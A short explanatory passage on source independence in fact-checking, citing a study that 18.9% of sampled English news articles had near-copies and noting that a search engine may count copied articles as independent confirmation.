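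The search also has to reach a source that did not copy the rumour. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had near-copies from another outlet, not counting reworded stories. An engine that distrusts three matching replies but accepts three matching news articles may still be treating copies as independent evidence.
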